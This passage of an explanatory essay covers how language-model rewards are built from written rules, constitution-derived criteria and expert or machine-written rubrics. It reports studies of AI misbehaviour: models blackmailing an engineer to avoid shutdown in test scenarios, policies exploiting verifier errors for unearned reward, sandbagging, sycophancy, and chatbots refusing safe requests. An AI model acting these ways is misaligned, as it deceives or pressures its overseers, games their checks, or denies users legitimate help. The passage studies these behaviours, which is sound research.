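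error = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

The error is zero when the better answer leads by at least 1 point.

### One refusal in numbers

Suppose a user asks for an email that impersonates a bank and tricks people into giving away their passwords. This invented example uses three features instead of 20:

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed |
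|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B: "What a disgusting request. I won't do it." | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C: Writes the email | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The helpfulness score alone would put the fraudulent email first. Suppose the weights start at 1 for refusing, −1.5 for being judgmental and −2 for disallowed content. The total rewards are then

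A = 0.5 + 1×0.9 − 1.5×0.1 − 2×0 = 1.25

B = 0.6 + 1×0.9 − 1.5×0.9 − 2×0 = 0.15

C = 2.0 + 1×0 − 1.5×0 − 2×0.9 = 0.2

The polite refusal scores more than 1 point above the other two, but the email still scores slightly higher than the rude refusal. The error for that pair is 1 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 1.05, so the program increases the penalty for disallowed content. With the penalty at −3.5, the email's total falls to −1.15 and all three errors are zero.

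With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests for each type of response are enough. The team can also count ranking errors on answers it has set aside before training the language model.

These weights work only with this reward model. If OpenAI replaced it with one that gave the email a helpfulness score of 5, the email's total would be 5 − 3.15 = 1.85 and it would beat the polite refusal, although nobody had changed a rule. Raising the weight on speed in the driving reward had the same effect on the tailgater. Here the problem is easy to fix, because the program can refit the weights to the new reward model.

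Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave 1 point to an ideal answer, 1/3 to an acceptable answer with flaws in its style, −1/3 to an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 to disallowed content. With these weights, a medium-sized chatbot scored 93.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 94.1 with the fitted weights. The small difference is consistent with Dawes's finding that the exact weights in a linear model often matter little.

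But with the hand-set weights, only 3 percent of the chatbot's hard refusals had the ideal style, compared with 77 percent with the fitted weights. Multiplying all the hand-set weights by ten raised their figure to 68 percent. This left the ratios between the weights unchanged, so the problem was mostly that the rules as a group had too little weight relative to the helpfulness score.

### Rules against human ratings

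For comparison, the team trained another chatbot on human safety ratings. The annotators had worked on similar requests for several months and had detailed instructions. Researchers then judged answers from each chatbot without knowing which one had written them:

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
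| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is twice the product of the two percentages divided by their sum, which penalizes a chatbot for doing badly on either one. Training on human ratings made the chatbot completely safe in this test, but it refused about one safe request in seven, including one about the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

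The lead of 97.1 over 95.8 is small given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. But only 70 of the 353 requests called for a refusal, which probably raised the helpfulness-only chatbot's score. On 790 unsafe requests from public chat logs, that chatbot avoided disallowed content only 69 percent of the time. The chatbot with written rules managed 96 percent and the one with human ratings 99.8 percent, so a company that cared only about preventing dangerous answers would still choose human ratings.

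The rules needed much less human labeling. Researchers labeled 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the verifier's instructions. A medium-sized chatbot trained on human ratings of just 518 answers had a combined score of 81.5, compared with 94.1 with the rules. Different people labeled the two sets, so the comparison is rough.

The features depend on the verifier's accuracy, which averaged 44 percent on the labeled answers for the smallest model, worse than chance. It rose to 68, 75 and 94 percent as the models got larger. But larger models were not better at every proposition. The second-smallest correctly judged whether an answer said it couldn't help 94 percent of the time, but the next size up did so only 29 percent of the time. The researchers had tuned the instructions by hand, presumably for the largest model, which they used in the main experiments. Someone who changes the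 verifier therefore has to check every proposition again, even if the policy has stayed the same.

Elicitation was easier than for most expert systems because Mu and colleagues assume that the people responsible have already agreed on a policy. Their method starts from that policy, much as business rules software started from a bank's lending manual. They say the method would be harder to apply to something like essay quality, where writing explicit rules takes real effort. For such tasks they suggest using rules for simple requirements, such as "don't use slang", and a reward model trained on human judgments for the rest.

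### Human ratings also go out of date

Both written rules and the human ratings that would replace them need upkeep. Mu and colleagues argue that ratings become outdated when a company changes its safety policy, when models become more capable, or when people start using the models differently. After a policy change, someone can edit a rule in minutes, but the company may have to pay people to redo thousands of ratings.

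Ratings can also contain errors that are hard to see. Some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was no help to users in other countries. In the first training run on human ratings, the chatbot refused every safe request in the test. The team traced this to the annotators' instructions, which had not said how often to include a refusal among the answers to a safe request. Only a third of those requests had one, so the reward model was trained on too few low-rated refusals. The researchers then replaced one answer to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. The table shows results from after this change.

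One experiment tests the argument more directly. A chatbot trained on ratings from an outdated safety policy refused too many safe requests, and none of its hard refusals had the style that the current policy called for. Adding the written rules reduced unnecessary refusals by about 10 percentage points, and 75 percent of hard refusals then had the right style. The 75 percent figure may be too high, because the verifier that measured style had also supplied the training reward.

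This is good evidence that new rules can correct for old data. It is little help in judging how much work the rules themselves need, because neither the paper nor OpenAI's own summary reports how often the company edits its rules or how long that takes. Digital's records for XCON were far more informative on this. Editing a rule also doesn't change the chatbot's behavior until the chatbot has had more training, and even a correct rule may not be enough. The chatbot's soft refusals were poor until the team trained it on about four times as many requests of that type.

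A year later, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), three of whom had also worked on the rule-based rewards, argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model either to comply or to refuse can make it brittle. A question about biology or computer security may have a safe general answer, while a detailed one would help an attacker, so neither a full answer nor a refusal is right. The new method, a more basic change than revising a rule, rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. OpenAI reported that it made GPT-5 both safer and more helpful.

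MYCIN had a similar coverage problem with McCarthy's cholera patient. Fitting the weights better would not have helped in either case, because the list lacked the needed option.

### A constitution becomes 329 criteria

The rule-based rewards covered four kinds of unsafe content. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to cover almost everything a general-purpose assistant does. They started from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave.

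Claude Opus 4.7 did the knowledge engineer's job by turning each passage about behavior in the document into a criterion with a definition, a scale and notes for the verifier. One criterion measures whether an answer yields when a user makes a clever argument for crossing a line that Claude should never cross. An answer scores 0 if it stays firm, 1 if it wavers, and 2 if it crosses the line or comes close.

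The researchers then had models apply the criteria to sample answers repeatedly, and revised any criteria that gave inconsistent scores. They split "political balance" into one criterion for liberal arguments and another for conservative ones, because an answer that argues both sides well is different from one that argues neither. They dropped the criterion for deliberate underperformance because nobody can tell from one answer whether a model could have done better. Without that criterion, a model could underperform deliberately and not lose reward.

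Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, took more work. The first version of the criterion checked for praise, but some poems deserve praise. The final version compares two answers. If a user says "I really like this poem" and the model rates it 4 out of 5, the verifier has the model rate the same poem without the user's opinion. If the rating drops to 2, the first answer was sycophantic.

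The finished list has 329 criteria. That is far fewer than XCON's 6,200 rules, but Ng and Russell's argument that a reward is a succinct description of a task looks weaker for an assistant that does thousands of tasks. To reduce the amount of grading, the researchers used only the 89 criteria whose scores varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Even so, Google's Gemma 3 12B, one of the three models they tested, produced about 2.35 million grades.

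Each model also supplied the data for its own weights. It read the whole constitution, then ranked several answers to a question by repeatedly picking the best of those left. A program found the weights that made these rankings most likely, assuming that an answer's chance of being picked is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. For example, if two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the chance of the first being picked is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73 percent.

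### What changed when the weights changed

The researchers then changed some weights by hand to see whether the model's behavior would follow. Suppose a question about gun control has two possible answers. The first develops the liberal case well (3 points) and the conservative case poorly (1 point), and its reward is 5. The second does the reverse and its reward is 4. An adjustment that adds 1 for each conservative point and subtracts 1 for each liberal point gives

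first answer = 5 + 1 − 3 = 3

second answer = 4 + 3 − 1 = 6

The second answer now wins, and nobody had to collect new judgments.

For each training question, the researchers picked the answer with the highest adjusted reward and trained the model to imitate it. In the political experiment, all three models moved in the intended direction, including on seven groups of topics, such as guns and abortion, that were not in the training data. The researchers could move two of the models, Gemma and Qwen3 14B, at least as far in each direction as any of the existing models in the comparison.

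Raising the weights on four helpfulness criteria made the models more helpful but also more harmful, even though the weights on the harm criteria stayed the same. The trade-off was partly unavoidable because the test used requests where the more helpful answer was also the less safe one. Developers can use the weights to choose a balance between helpfulness and safety, but not to remove the trade-off.

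Other interactions were mild. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness. Raising the helpfulness weights mostly preserved the models' political order but made some of the most conservative ones more liberal, especially versions of Gemma. The researchers think some overlap is natural because judgments about harm are partly political. General knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, though some trained models scored below the originals.

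This result is much better than XCON's history would suggest for a list of 89 interacting items. However, the researchers tested adjustments to only a few of the criteria. They also wrote the candidate answers in advance and made them differ in the relevant ways, so a more conservative or less sycophantic answer was always available. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and can find high-scoring ones that nobody expected. Imitating the best of a few prepared answers gives it much less chance to exploit a gap in the criteria. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this and say a behavior missing from the list could still become a way to raise the reward.

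### When the fitted weights are wrong

The fitting program gave sycophancy a positive weight for Gemma, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy and Gemma was given the whole document when it ranked the answers. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for the third model, GPT-OSS 20B. These results may be partly due to chance, since each program fitted 89 weights to only about 800 rankings.

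The researchers could see the wrong sign and correct it, whereas an ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing. When they added a penalty for sycophancy, all three models' ratings depended much less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike the work. The models had trained on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to written arguments. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the verifier's scores are imprecise.

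The researchers also tried a version in which good behaviors could not have negative weights and bad ones could not have positive weights, so the data determined only the size of each weight. This version is close to the division of labor Dawes recommended, and it produced similar results.

A short list of features can also keep a model from learning a bias in its training judgments. In another experiment, each model recommended one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers corrupted a growing share of the training judgments to favor the stereotypical job. Policies that learned from ordinary reward models picked up the bias and applied it even to movie recommendations, while those that learned from the written criteria hardly changed.

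The criteria measure whether an answer depends on the person's gender, but not which gender it favors, so no weight on them could reward giving women the jobs that women usually do. That gap was useful here, but a gap like it would just as effectively prevent the model from learning a distinction that the developers wanted it to learn.

### Judgment instead of rules

Anthropic's earlier training method used short principles, which Mu and colleagues criticized for leaving a model too much discretion to decide what is harmful. OpenAI responded by writing more detailed rules. Anthropic instead wrote a long constitution that explains its reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles in new situations "rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

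Askell and colleagues accept that rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly. The constitution therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be very damaging or where someone might exploit flexibility. Otherwise they favor judgment, because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", which is the coverage difficulty. Their comparison with experienced professionals who don't need rigid checklists fits the Dreyfus brothers' view of expertise.

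The constitution also argues that training a model to follow a narrow rule may change how it behaves in general. This argument doesn't apply to expert systems such as PUFF, where a bad rule did not affect how the program applied its other rules. The constitution's example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the person might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. OpenAI's rule for soft refusals also requires the chatbot to encourage professional help, but only in conversations about self-harm, where the advice is much more likely to be right.

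Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, defended rules in a personal essay, *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026). He thinks Anthropic overlooks one of the main reasons for having rules, which is that people can debate a rule, decide on it, and then all follow it even if some of them disagree. OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to its own rules for models. On this view, some upkeep of the rules is desirable because it is how people change their minds about what a model should do. Barak also wants models to use judgment in situations nobody foresaw, but to do so by interpreting the rules, as a judge does, rather than making up their own.

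The best evidence for Anthropic's approach comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). In *Teaching Claude Why*, they describe tests that tempt a model to do something unethical in a fictional situation, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it gave in:

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Rate of misbehavior |
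|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| It also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of the right behavior helped only a little until the examples included the reasons for it. The advice examples were the most efficient, although they looked least like the test, and they also led to better results in a broader check of the model's behavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on temptations like those in the test, almost never used blackmail in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

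Clancey argued that people need the reasons behind MYCIN's rules to know when to make an exception. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that reasons help a language model in much the same way. They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which were written for the test. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

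These results do not show that judgment works better than a reward made of written rules. The experiments compared examples with and without reasons, and nobody trained the same model with OpenAI's rules to see how it would behave in unfamiliar situations. The most efficient method also depended on written guidance. A model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant section of the constitution, and without that step the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent instead of 1 percent.

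Anthropic still uses reinforcement learning, which needs rewards. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward that encourages it to cheat. They say developers still need a way to make sure rewards agree with the constitution. Explaining the reasons to the model has therefore not removed the need to specify the reward correctly.

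## Experts writing rubrics for medical and professional answers

OpenAI's safety rules started from a policy the company had already agreed on. No such document defines a good answer to a patient with chest pain, so AI developers pay doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write rubrics that list what a good answer contains. Developers use these rubrics to test finished models, and increasingly as rewards in training.

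### One rubric for one question

Suppose a user writes that their chest has felt tight and painful for an hour. An invented rubric for this question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +9 |
| Tells the user not to drive | +5 |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as shortness of breath | +4 |
| Says the pain is probably a strained muscle | −8 |

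A verifier decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points, which is 18 here. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance and not to drive scores 14/18, or 0.78. One that recommends an ambulance and asks about other symptoms, but blames a strained muscle, scores

(9 + 4 − 8) / 18 = 0.28

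If the physician had subtracted 3 points for the false reassurance instead of 8, the second answer would have scored 0.56. The physician therefore has to know what belongs on the list and how bad it is to reassure someone while sending for an ambulance.

### HealthBench and its 262 physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers in this way. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, according to *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a similar project in law and finance. Physicians wrote the criteria, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 262 physicians were involved in total. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on how important the physician thinks it is.

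The physicians' judgments were sometimes inconsistent. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for use in Japan. They found one rubric that both awarded 7 points and subtracted 10 for stopping a medication. Another subtracted 8 points for first-aid instructions that a good answer should include. More than a third of the problems the team corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics rather than from translation or differences between countries. MYCIN's builders had put a "czar" in charge of preventing such contradictions.

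Other criteria were correct only in the settings their writers had in mind. In a chest pain case from Brazil, an answer earned 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. After the case was machine-translated into Japanese, none of 54 answers from 18 models met this criterion. When the criterion instead required 119, Japan's ambulance number, 48 of the 54 met it. Compton and Jansen had noticed the same problem with pathologists' explanations, which were good in context but did not work as general rules.

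OpenAI also checked whether physicians agree when they apply the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met one of 34 shared criteria. Two physicians judged most cases, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of them. Agreement on 77.5 percent sounds high, but the physicians marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time. Two people guessing at that rate would agree in

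0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.65

or 65 percent of cases. The physicians therefore closed only a little over a third of the gap between guessing and perfect agreement.

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether answers meet its rubric criteria, and the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. OpenAI's analysis, apparently using a stricter measure, put both kinds of agreement between 55 and 75 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of 1 on macro F1, which weights performance on met and unmet criteria equally.

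Matching physicians is a modest achievement when they disagree this often, and newer models do not always manage it. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models on five clinical scoring tasks. The best matched or beat the physicians' agreement with one another on some tasks, but no model did so on all five. The three commercial models also disagreed with each other when scoring the same answers with the same rubric.

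Clearer criteria would probably not remove much of the disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent. Most of the rest depended on the particular case, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict it well from the wording, the medical specialty or the length of the answer. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation left out information they needed, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain. The missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

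### Lawyers and financial professionals

PRBench comes from the data company Scale AI. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 rubric criteria. They based the tasks on questions that they or their clients might ask. The legal experts had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience.

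To set a weight, the expert first picks one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. An "important" criterion, for example, is worth 4 to 7 points. This should make weights more consistent, because experts can usually say whether an answer would be acceptable without something, even when they can't say whether it deserves 6 points or 7.

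One PRBench task is to explain how a bank can keep enough easily sold assets during a market shock. An answer earns 10 points for the correct formula for the bank's liquidity ratio, 10 for giving at least three numerical warning signs, and 7 for saying that the bank should arrange secured borrowing in advance. Another criterion gives 10 points only if the answer lists all four steps to take after a warning. That seems to break PRBench's rule that each criterion should test one thing, since an answer with three of the steps gets no points for that criterion.

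A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and an independent expert later endorsed 93.9 percent of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. This is a weaker test than checking whether the list of criteria was complete or the weights were right. When two experts graded the same answers, their macro F1 was 0.813, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.802 against the experts.

### When two clinicians write their own rubrics

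Approving a criterion is easier than thinking of one. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a better test of elicitation, because two clinicians independently wrote a rubric for each of 823 cases. The rubrics assess Hyperscribe, a program that listens to medical appointments and updates patients' records.

Before writing a rubric, each clinician compared three to five sets of notes that Hyperscribe had produced for the case and picked the best and the worst. As with ripple-down rules, this gave the expert two examples to tell apart. An AI scorer then used the finished rubric to score the best and worst notes three times each. The rubric passed only if every score for the best notes was higher than every score for the worst.

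Twenty clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, but only a little over half reliably reproduced their own author's preference between notes. Some of the rubrics that failed may have been early drafts, or the scorer may have misapplied them. Sometimes the notes were too similar, and one reviewer complained of looking for "a distinction without meaningful difference". Still, a failure rate of nearly half suggests that clinicians often knew which notes they preferred but failed to state why in a form that a model could apply.

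The rubrics that passed did not always agree with each other either. Shah and colleagues ranked ten sets of notes with each rubric in a pair and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the share of note-set pairs that both rubrics order the same way is (1 + tau) / 2. The median tau was between 0.38 and 0.57 for different versions of Hyperscribe, so the two clinicians' rubrics agreed on roughly 69 to 79 percent of these pairs, compared with 50 percent expected from random rankings.

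| Project | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Is this criterion accurate, relevant and well constructed? | An independent expert said yes for 93.9% |
| JHealthBench-L | Does this criterion need changing? | Both reviewers said no for 93.6% |
| HealthBench | Does this answer meet this criterion? | Same verdict in 77.5% of cases |
| JHealthBench-L | Does this answer meet this criterion? | Same verdict on 75.6% of items |
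| Hyperscribe | Which notes score higher on each clinician's own rubric? | Same order for roughly 69–79% of pairs |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, but experts seem to agree much more about whether a criterion is reasonable than about what follows from it. This helps explain how HealthBench could end up with contradictory weights even though each physician probably had a sensible reason for them.

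The clinicians wrote the rubrics fairly quickly, spending an average of 17.7 minutes on each one that passed, including the time to read the case. At $100 an hour, each would cost $29.50. The median rubric had five criteria, which works out to about three and a half minutes per criterion. Each of PUFF's rules took up to 55 minutes of an expert's time, but it applied to every patient whose results matched, while each of these criteria applies to only one case.

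### The market for experts

Several companies now recruit professionals to do this work. Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023, first matched engineers with technology companies, but changed its business after AI developers kept asking for experts who could produce training data. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80 percent of them in the United States. The company says it pays an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day. That would buy about 23,000 hours of work a day, or about 2,900 eight-hour shifts.

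One of the company's listings, *Expert Model Trainer*, offers $50 to $140 an hour and mentions doctors, lawyers, management consultants, journalists and financial analysts. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that a few contractors earn far more, and compares writing a rubric to designing a bar exam. Many contractors need the money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with second jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a very difficult job market.

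In *You Could Be Next*, a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza (2026) describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT. Mercor put her on a project with several hundred other people. They wrote questions a chatbot user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told Katya whose AI she was helping to train or what the project was for.

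The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was over. Mercor then offered her a job grading chatbot conversations. The introductory meeting was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Such short notice seems normal. In *Rubrics Evaluator (Professional experience)*, Mercor tells consultants that it keeps listings open whether or not it has a matching project that week.

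### The expert as knowledge engineer

Katya wrote the criteria herself, without a knowledge engineer to turn her answers into formal rules. She could use ordinary language because a language model can read it. This removes one of the main obstacles to the growth of the expert systems industry. Teknowledge needed graduates with master's degrees in AI to build its programs, but Mercor can hire a lawyer who has never written code.

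The expert now does part of the knowledge engineer's job. PRBench's contributors had to write criteria that were objective, did not overlap, and contained all the information a verifier needed. Scale AI also used reviewers and automatic checks to catch mistakes, much as a knowledge engineer would have tidied up an expert's answers.

Showing experts the system's mistakes is the step most at risk of being skipped. PUFF's and XCON's experts remembered much of what they had left out only when they saw the program get a case wrong. Shah's clinicians had real notes to compare, but someone in Katya's position may never see how a model trained on their criteria behaves. If the project has ended, the developer may also be unable to ask the expert why a criterion was worth 7 points. Similarly, Clancey could not work out the reasons for some of MYCIN's rules by reading them.

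Most of the criteria belong to a single question, so changing one does not affect the scores for other questions. XCON's engineers did not have this advantage. But every new question needs its own list. General criteria would take less work, but *RubricRAG* (2026) found that criteria physicians had written for a specific question were better at separating good answers from bad ones.

### Rubrics written by language models

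Training can require rubrics for far more questions than physicians have time to write them for. Shah and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model write a rubric for each of their 823 cases, at about 2 cents per rubric. For *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote rubrics for about 110,000 questions. At $29.50 per rubric, clinicians would have charged more than $3 million for that many, and their rubrics would have been much shorter.

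RubricHub creates its rubrics in three stages. First, several models each write a list of criteria based on the question, a sample answer and some general principles. A model then merges the lists, keeping the higher weight when two criteria differ only in weight. Finally, a model compares two excellent answers and adds stricter criteria that might separate them, so that strong models still have something to improve.

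One of the published rubrics is for a patient whose foot turns red on the floor a few weeks after ankle surgery. It has 30 criteria worth 228 points. Many are sensible, such as listing the symptoms that need urgent attention (10 points) and telling the surgeon about the color change (9 points). The last five are stranger:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Uses and defines the exact phrase "dependent rubor" | 10 |
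| Ends with a disclaimer that includes "I am an AI assistant" | 8 |
| Puts the safety warnings in a numbered list with bold headings | 9 |
| Has a section called "What to Expect Next" with at least three bullet points | 7 |
| Uses and explains the exact term "vasomotor instability" | 8 |

These add up to 42 points, or 18 percent of the total. A doctor who explained the problem perfectly in plain English would lose all of them. They probably came from the third stage, since a model that has to find differences between two excellent answers may end up with differences in wording and layout.

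The merging also left some near-duplicates. Three criteria, worth 28 points in total, reward explaining that gravity makes blood pool in the foot, and two, worth 19 in total, reward mentioning warning signs. The weight on an idea therefore depends partly on how many times the models happened to mention it.

This is only one rubric, and models trained on RubricHub do well on HealthBench. But Li and colleagues compared their rubrics with other machine-written ones, not with physicians' rubrics. They also found that people and the larger models mostly agreed on whether answers met the criteria. This shows that the criteria are easy to check, but not that they require only what patients need to read, since anyone can check whether an answer includes the phrase "dependent rubor".

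Direct comparisons of machine-written and human-written rubrics give mixed results. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a test on 1,147 pairs of answers that researchers chose because they were hard to judge. Replacing machine-written rubrics with human ones made models' judgments 27 percent more accurate on average. The machine-written rubrics concentrated on features such as format and length and neglected unstated requirements such as safety. Giving the models more time to think did not close the gap. The difference would probably be smaller for easier pairs.

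Shah and colleagues' results are more favorable to the machines. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, a clinician's rubric agreed more closely with the other clinician's than with o3's. For the last three, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other:

| Hyperscribe versions | Two clinicians (median tau) | Clinician and o3 (median tau) |
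|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

The paper attributes this partly to better machine-written rubrics. However, o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics could not have improved from one version to the next. The notes improved instead, so much that clinicians found them harder to rank. The later results show that o3 can stand in for a second clinician when the differences between notes are small, but its rubrics did worse when the differences were larger. Hyperscribe's maker funded the study.

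### What experts still have to decide

Combining the two approaches saves a lot of writing. For *JHealthBench-L*, GPT-5.5 proposed Japanese versions of HealthBench's criteria and cited its sources. Specialists accepted its proposals for 80.7 percent of the criteria, kept a plain translation for 14.5 percent, and rewrote only 4.4 percent. The model was good at replacing foreign drugs, guidelines and institutions but tended to add detail. Physicians did most of the work of splitting criteria, deleting redundant ones and correcting weights.

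Hisada and colleagues conclude that structure and weights need a specialist's judgment. They are probably right, but their experiment is a weak test of this because GPT-5.5 was instructed not to change the weights. The physicians who wrote HealthBench had also already decided what each rubric should cover. The Japanese team changed only 14 of about a thousand weights. Either most of the original weights were reasonable, or the reviewers tended to accept the weights they were shown.

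*Rubricon* (2026) presents a method for automatically improving machine-written rubrics, but still recommends that experts always review the results. It says reviewing takes far less time than writing rubrics from scratch. However, reviewers may notice a bad criterion more easily than a missing one.

Elicitation has therefore become easier in the way that mattered most to the expert systems industry. Experts can state a criterion in their own words within minutes, and a model can write a first draft for almost nothing. The harder part is now choosing the criteria and deciding how much each should count. Dawes's research suggests that experts will be better at choosing criteria than at weighting them. Even choosing them can be difficult when a quality is hard to put into words. Shah's clinicians said that one of the hardest things to turn into a criterion was whether the notes captured a patient's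 emotions.

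## Training on rubrics: what models exploited and which repairs helped

Training on rubrics can work well. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Their best method improved scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with a simpler method in which another language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 to produce the reward.

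A smaller experiment helps explain the HealthBench gain. Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench questions, using a different reward each time, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, by comparison with a good answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric based on a good answer | 35.9% |
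| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric or a good answer alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. The machine-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' rubrics when the model that wrote them had a good answer to work from.

The content of the rubrics mattered more than the weights, as it had for MYCIN. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional did not lower the score (38.8 percent without them, 37.2 percent with them), but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 percent. The best method gave the verifier the whole rubric and asked for a single overall score instead of adding up hand-set weights.

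GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward during training and also graded the final HealthBench answers, so the HealthBench gain may partly reflect the model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more reliable because those questions have known answers, but it was much smaller.

### Credit for things the answer did not say

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but had no influence on training.

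On the original model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent of each.

To find out whether the policy learned to exploit the remaining errors, the researchers checked every 25 training steps which criteria the verifier had just begun to mark as met. They then calculated the share of that new credit that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the new credit was worth 20 points and the whole panel rejected 13, the rate would be 65 percent.

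| Verifier | Medical credit rejected | Science credit rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, almost two-thirds of the policy's apparent improvement came from verifier errors. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising. Larger policies exploited the verifier just as much. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the HealthBench score improved until the end of the run.

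Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these errors into three kinds, which were about equally common. The verifier gave credit when an answer met only some parts of a criterion, when it implied the required statement but never made it, or when it made a related claim instead of the right one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, in nearly the same proportions. Better-written criteria could prevent some of the errors. For example, PRBench's 10-point criterion for listing all four steps after a warning would be safer as four separate criteria.

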